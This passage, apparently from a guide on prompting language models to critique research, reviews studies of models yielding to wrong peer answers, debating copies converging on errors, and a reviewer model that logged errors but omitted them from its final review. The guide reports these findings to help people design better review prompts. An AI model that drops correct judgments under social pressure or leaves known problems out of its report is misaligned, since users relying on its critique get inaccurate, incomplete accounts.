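Hussain and Nielbo then tried six remedies. They measured *Resistance*, the share of correct answers a model kept when four peers were wrong, and *Receptivity*, the share of mistakes it corrected when four peers were right. In the devil's advocate condition, one of the four gave a different wrong answer. These are the results on MMLU, in percent:

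| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 59.6 |
| A devil's advocate among the peers | 76.4 | 55.9 |
| Focus only on the question and the facts | 80.0 | 53.8 |
| Act as a confident, independent expert | 79.4 | 50.1 |
| Change your answer only for a specific reason | 79.8 | 48.9 |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8 | 44.3 |
| Work through the question step by step | 77.5 | 61.8 |

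Suppose a model disagrees with its four peers on 100 questions and each side is right on 50. Without a remedy, the model keeps about 37 of its correct answers and corrects about 30 of its mistakes. If the prompt tells it to reconsider the question, it keeps about 41 correct answers but corrects only 22 mistakes, so it ends up with fewer correct answers overall. If the model were right on 80 questions instead, the same instruction would save about six correct answers and lose three corrections. At these rates, the instruction helps only when the model is right in more than about two-thirds of its disagreements with the group.

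An instruction to stand firm makes a model trust its own answer more, but doesn't help it find out who is right. Step-by-step reasoning can help in subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. In those subjects, it raised Resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and Receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In subjects that mostly require recall, it made no reliable difference to either. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after noticing this pattern, but a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

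A critic should therefore check the breathing abstract before it reads any other review. The score depends more on judgment, and a prompt that makes the critic more independent in scoring will probably also make it slower to accept a fair correction.

### Naming checks instead of an identity

A prompt can specify what to examine without assigning the critic a role. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a report "as if you were a journal referee", and the other was 978 lines of instructions on how to check a paper. The table shows the percentage of errors each model found in the astrophysics papers.

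| Model | Referee sentence | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 |

GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing, perhaps because it already made most of these checks unprompted. Claude improved by about 23 percentage points on both numerical and mathematical errors, but by only 9 on general issues such as a mismatch between methods and results. Adding tools to run code and look up papers to the same instructions raised its total to 61.0%. Most systems in the study had false-positive rates below 10% on undamaged papers, although the rate varied with the prompt.

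A much shorter instruction can also help. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* tested one added sentence that told two older models to cross-check a paper's numbers and its descriptions of figures. With it, the models found 22.2% of the planted errors, up from 12.1%. The instruction was used only on papers with planted errors, so the models may have found more of them partly because they became readier to object.

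Catching an omission like the one in the breathing abstract requires a question about the missing information, such as "Does the study show that the groups were similar beforehand?" The user needs to know which questions suit the type of study, and a long list could draw attention away from flaws it doesn't cover.

Scoring criteria can also bring a model's scores closer to people's. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score answers to varied tasks from 1 to 5. The correlation with human scores was 0.487 when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer, 0.638 with criteria alone and 0.666 with both. A paper under review has no reference answer, so the rise from 0.487 to 0.638 is the one that applies to critique. Describing only the highest and lowest scores worked about as well as describing all five.

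*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed criteria made LLM judges' scores more consistent when the wording of the prompt changed. *ReviewerToo* (2025) reports that AI reviewers of research papers performed worse without the conference's instructions.

### Objections before the verdict

In the 1989 accountability experiment, people who expected to be questioned thought in simpler ways if they had to give their ratings first. This seems a good reason to ask a critic for its objections before its score, but tests of this order on models have given mixed results.

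In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two fairly small models judge whether medical and scientific answers met particular criteria. In five of eight settings, the judges were most accurate when they gave a verdict before writing a critique. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it.

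Some of the advantage of giving the verdict first reflects leniency. Judges that did so recognised more of the answers that met a criterion, but also passed more that didn't. Their critiques supported their verdicts more often in seven of eight settings, but this is weak evidence of good judgment, because a critique written after the verdict only has to defend a decision already made.

Yamauchi and colleagues' results suggest that writing feedback before the score matters most when the standard is vague. With neither criteria nor a model answer, it raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.422 to 0.487. With criteria but no model answer, the correlation was 0.641 without feedback and 0.638 with it. Each criterion was also much narrower than the question of whether a whole paper is sound. Asking for objections first is still sensible for a paper, because the main drawback is a longer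 reply and the author needs the objections anyway, but there is little reason to expect the order alone to improve the score.

### Several critics with different roles

The simplest way to use several critics is to ask one model for several scores and average them, though averaging can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. In Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment, averaging five scores gave a correlation of 0.666, compared with 0.635 for a single score produced without random variation.

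Giving AI reviewers different roles is meant to make their mistakes differ. *ReviewerToo* found that individual reviewer personas had distinctive biases, while structured groups of them predicted conference decisions more accurately and wrote reviews that judges rated more highly. But a group with several roles may still miss most errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error. The multi-role system built by Jin and colleagues found 15% of the errors, and AI-Scientist-v2, another prompted reviewer using the same underlying model, found 21%. ProReviewer, a much smaller model that investigates a paper and keeps a log, found 27%. It also noted some errors in its log but left them out of the final review, so it can help to ask for a critic's notes as well as its review.

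Adding critics brings diminishing returns. *AstroReview* (2025), a system for reviewing telescope proposals, uses two reviewers because additional ones mostly repeated the same comments. Its most elaborate version, which also summarised and verified the reviews, correctly classified only 46% of the deliberately weakened proposals. On a measure of how much reviews differ, the multi-agent system *ScholarPeer* (2026) scored 0.31 and human committees scored 0.43.

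*Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) describes a way to filter out weak objections. Six critics with different roles review a paper independently and write up to three comments each. They then assess each other's comments and discard any that at least three of the other five oppose.

Suppose each of five critics opposes 30% of valid comments and 70% of invalid ones. If the critics judge independently, the majority rule discards about 84% of the invalid comments and 16% of the valid ones. If they are so alike that they always agree, it discards 70% of the invalid comments and 30% of the valid ones, which is no better than a single critic and takes several times as much compute.

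Letting models debate can make their answers less accurate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model did better when they corrected their own answers in isolation than when they debated without guidance. Yao and colleagues observed debaters dropping their disagreements before reaching the right answer, which left them less accurate than a single model. Telling debaters that correct answers are rewarded doesn't seem to help, since such a prompt did not reduce switches from right answers to wrong ones in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025). Collecting separate reviews and checking each objection against the paper is therefore safer than having the critics reach a consensus.

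### Assigned and sincere dissent

A *devil's advocate* argues against a position because someone asked them to. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works as well as real disagreement, and describes two tests of it in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the earlier experiment, people used computers to discuss compensation for an injury, and everyone initially favoured a low sum. In some groups, one member appeared to disagree sincerely. In others, one member sent the same arguments, but the rest knew the experimenter had asked for them. People who faced sincere dissent considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view, which resembles the defensive bolstering in Tetlock's theory.

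Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested a devil's advocate who everyone knew believed the assigned position. Even this advocate did not lead people to think of more solutions to a management problem, but sincere dissent did. The arguments were again identical, so the assignment made the difference. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't change that person's mind.

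Other research favours sincere dissent but also gives some support to devil's advocates. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), a study of 201 employees and managers, found that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to prevent groups from seeking only information that favoured their preferred option. *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006) found that, among 135 groups choosing a job candidate, initial disagreement helped even when nobody had started with the right choice. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* notes that earlier studies found devil's advocates better than relying on experts without any conflict. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) found that groups persisted less with losing investments when they both disagreed at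 the outset and used a devil's advocate.

A model may have an advantage in this role. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) states that people find it hard to argue for something they don't believe, and cites an experiment in which a model acting as devil's advocate improved human groups' decisions under some conditions. But Carro and colleagues' debaters were also more persuasive when they defended their own prior view. Human readers may discount an objection if they know a prompt required it. Hiding the assignment might make the objection more effective, but it would be less honest.

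When the reader is another model, the answer a dissenter gives seems to matter more than the fact that it disagrees. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, a devil's advocate that gave a second wrong answer lowered Resistance in 14 of the 23 models. Replacing one of the four wrong peers with a correct one cut reversals from 22.8% to 15.3%. But their devil's advocate only stated an answer, so this result is weak evidence about a critic that argues its case in detail.

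The closest equivalent to sincere dissent is probably to ask models from different companies for independent reviews and look closely at where they disagree. That way, no model has to defend a view assigned in the prompt.

### Revising a weak prompt

Consider this request for a review of the breathing abstract:

> You are a strict, world-class reviewer. I wrote this abstract and I'm really pleased with it. Three colleagues think the study is sound. The journal rejects anything you score below 5. Score it out of 10 and explain why.

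The table shows it revised one change at a time. "Tested on critique" means researchers have tested this kind of change on feedback or reviews, but not with this exact wording.

| Change | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the remarks about authorship and being pleased, and start a new conversation | Such remarks made feedback more positive | Tested on critique |
| Delete the colleagues' verdict | Wrong peers can reverse a correct judgment | Tested only on other tasks |
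| Delete the rejection threshold | Mentioning consequences made some judges more lenient | Tested only on other tasks |
| Delete "strict, world-class reviewer" | Critical and expert prompts did not improve the ranking of papers | Tested on critique |
| Name the checks to make | Models found more planted errors | Tested on critique |
| Allow a check to find nothing wrong | Accountable people read meaning into irrelevant facts | Inferred from people |
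| Ask for objections before the score | Feedback first helped when the standard was vague, but verdict first sometimes did better | Tested only on other tasks |
| Describe the top and bottom of the scale | Scoring criteria brought scores closer to people's | Tested only on other tasks |
| Mention a reader who will ask questions, without giving that reader's views | People thought in more complex ways | Inferred from people |

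It is better not to replace "I wrote this" with "I did not write this", which may invite unfair criticism. It is also better to leave out what the score is for. If the colleagues gave reasons for their verdict, the user can show the critic those reasons after it has written its own objections. Mentioning a reader is the most speculative change, so it is worth trying the prompt with and without it.

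After these changes, the prompt reads:

> Another person will read your critique of the abstract below and ask you to explain and justify it. Check how participants came to be in each group, whether the study shows that the groups were similar beforehand, and whether the conclusion and recommendation go further than the results. For each problem, quote the relevant passage or say what is missing, and explain how it affects the conclusion. If a check finds no problem, say so. Then score how well the study supports its conclusion, from 1 to 10. A 1 means it provides no support, and a 10 means you can find no serious alternative explanation for the result.

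The user can send this prompt to two or three different models in separate conversations and check every objection against the abstract. *ReviewerToo* tested groups of reviewers on papers, though its reviewers had assigned personas. The user can also average the scores and ask in another conversation how likely each objection is to be correct, but the evidence for both steps comes only from other tasks.
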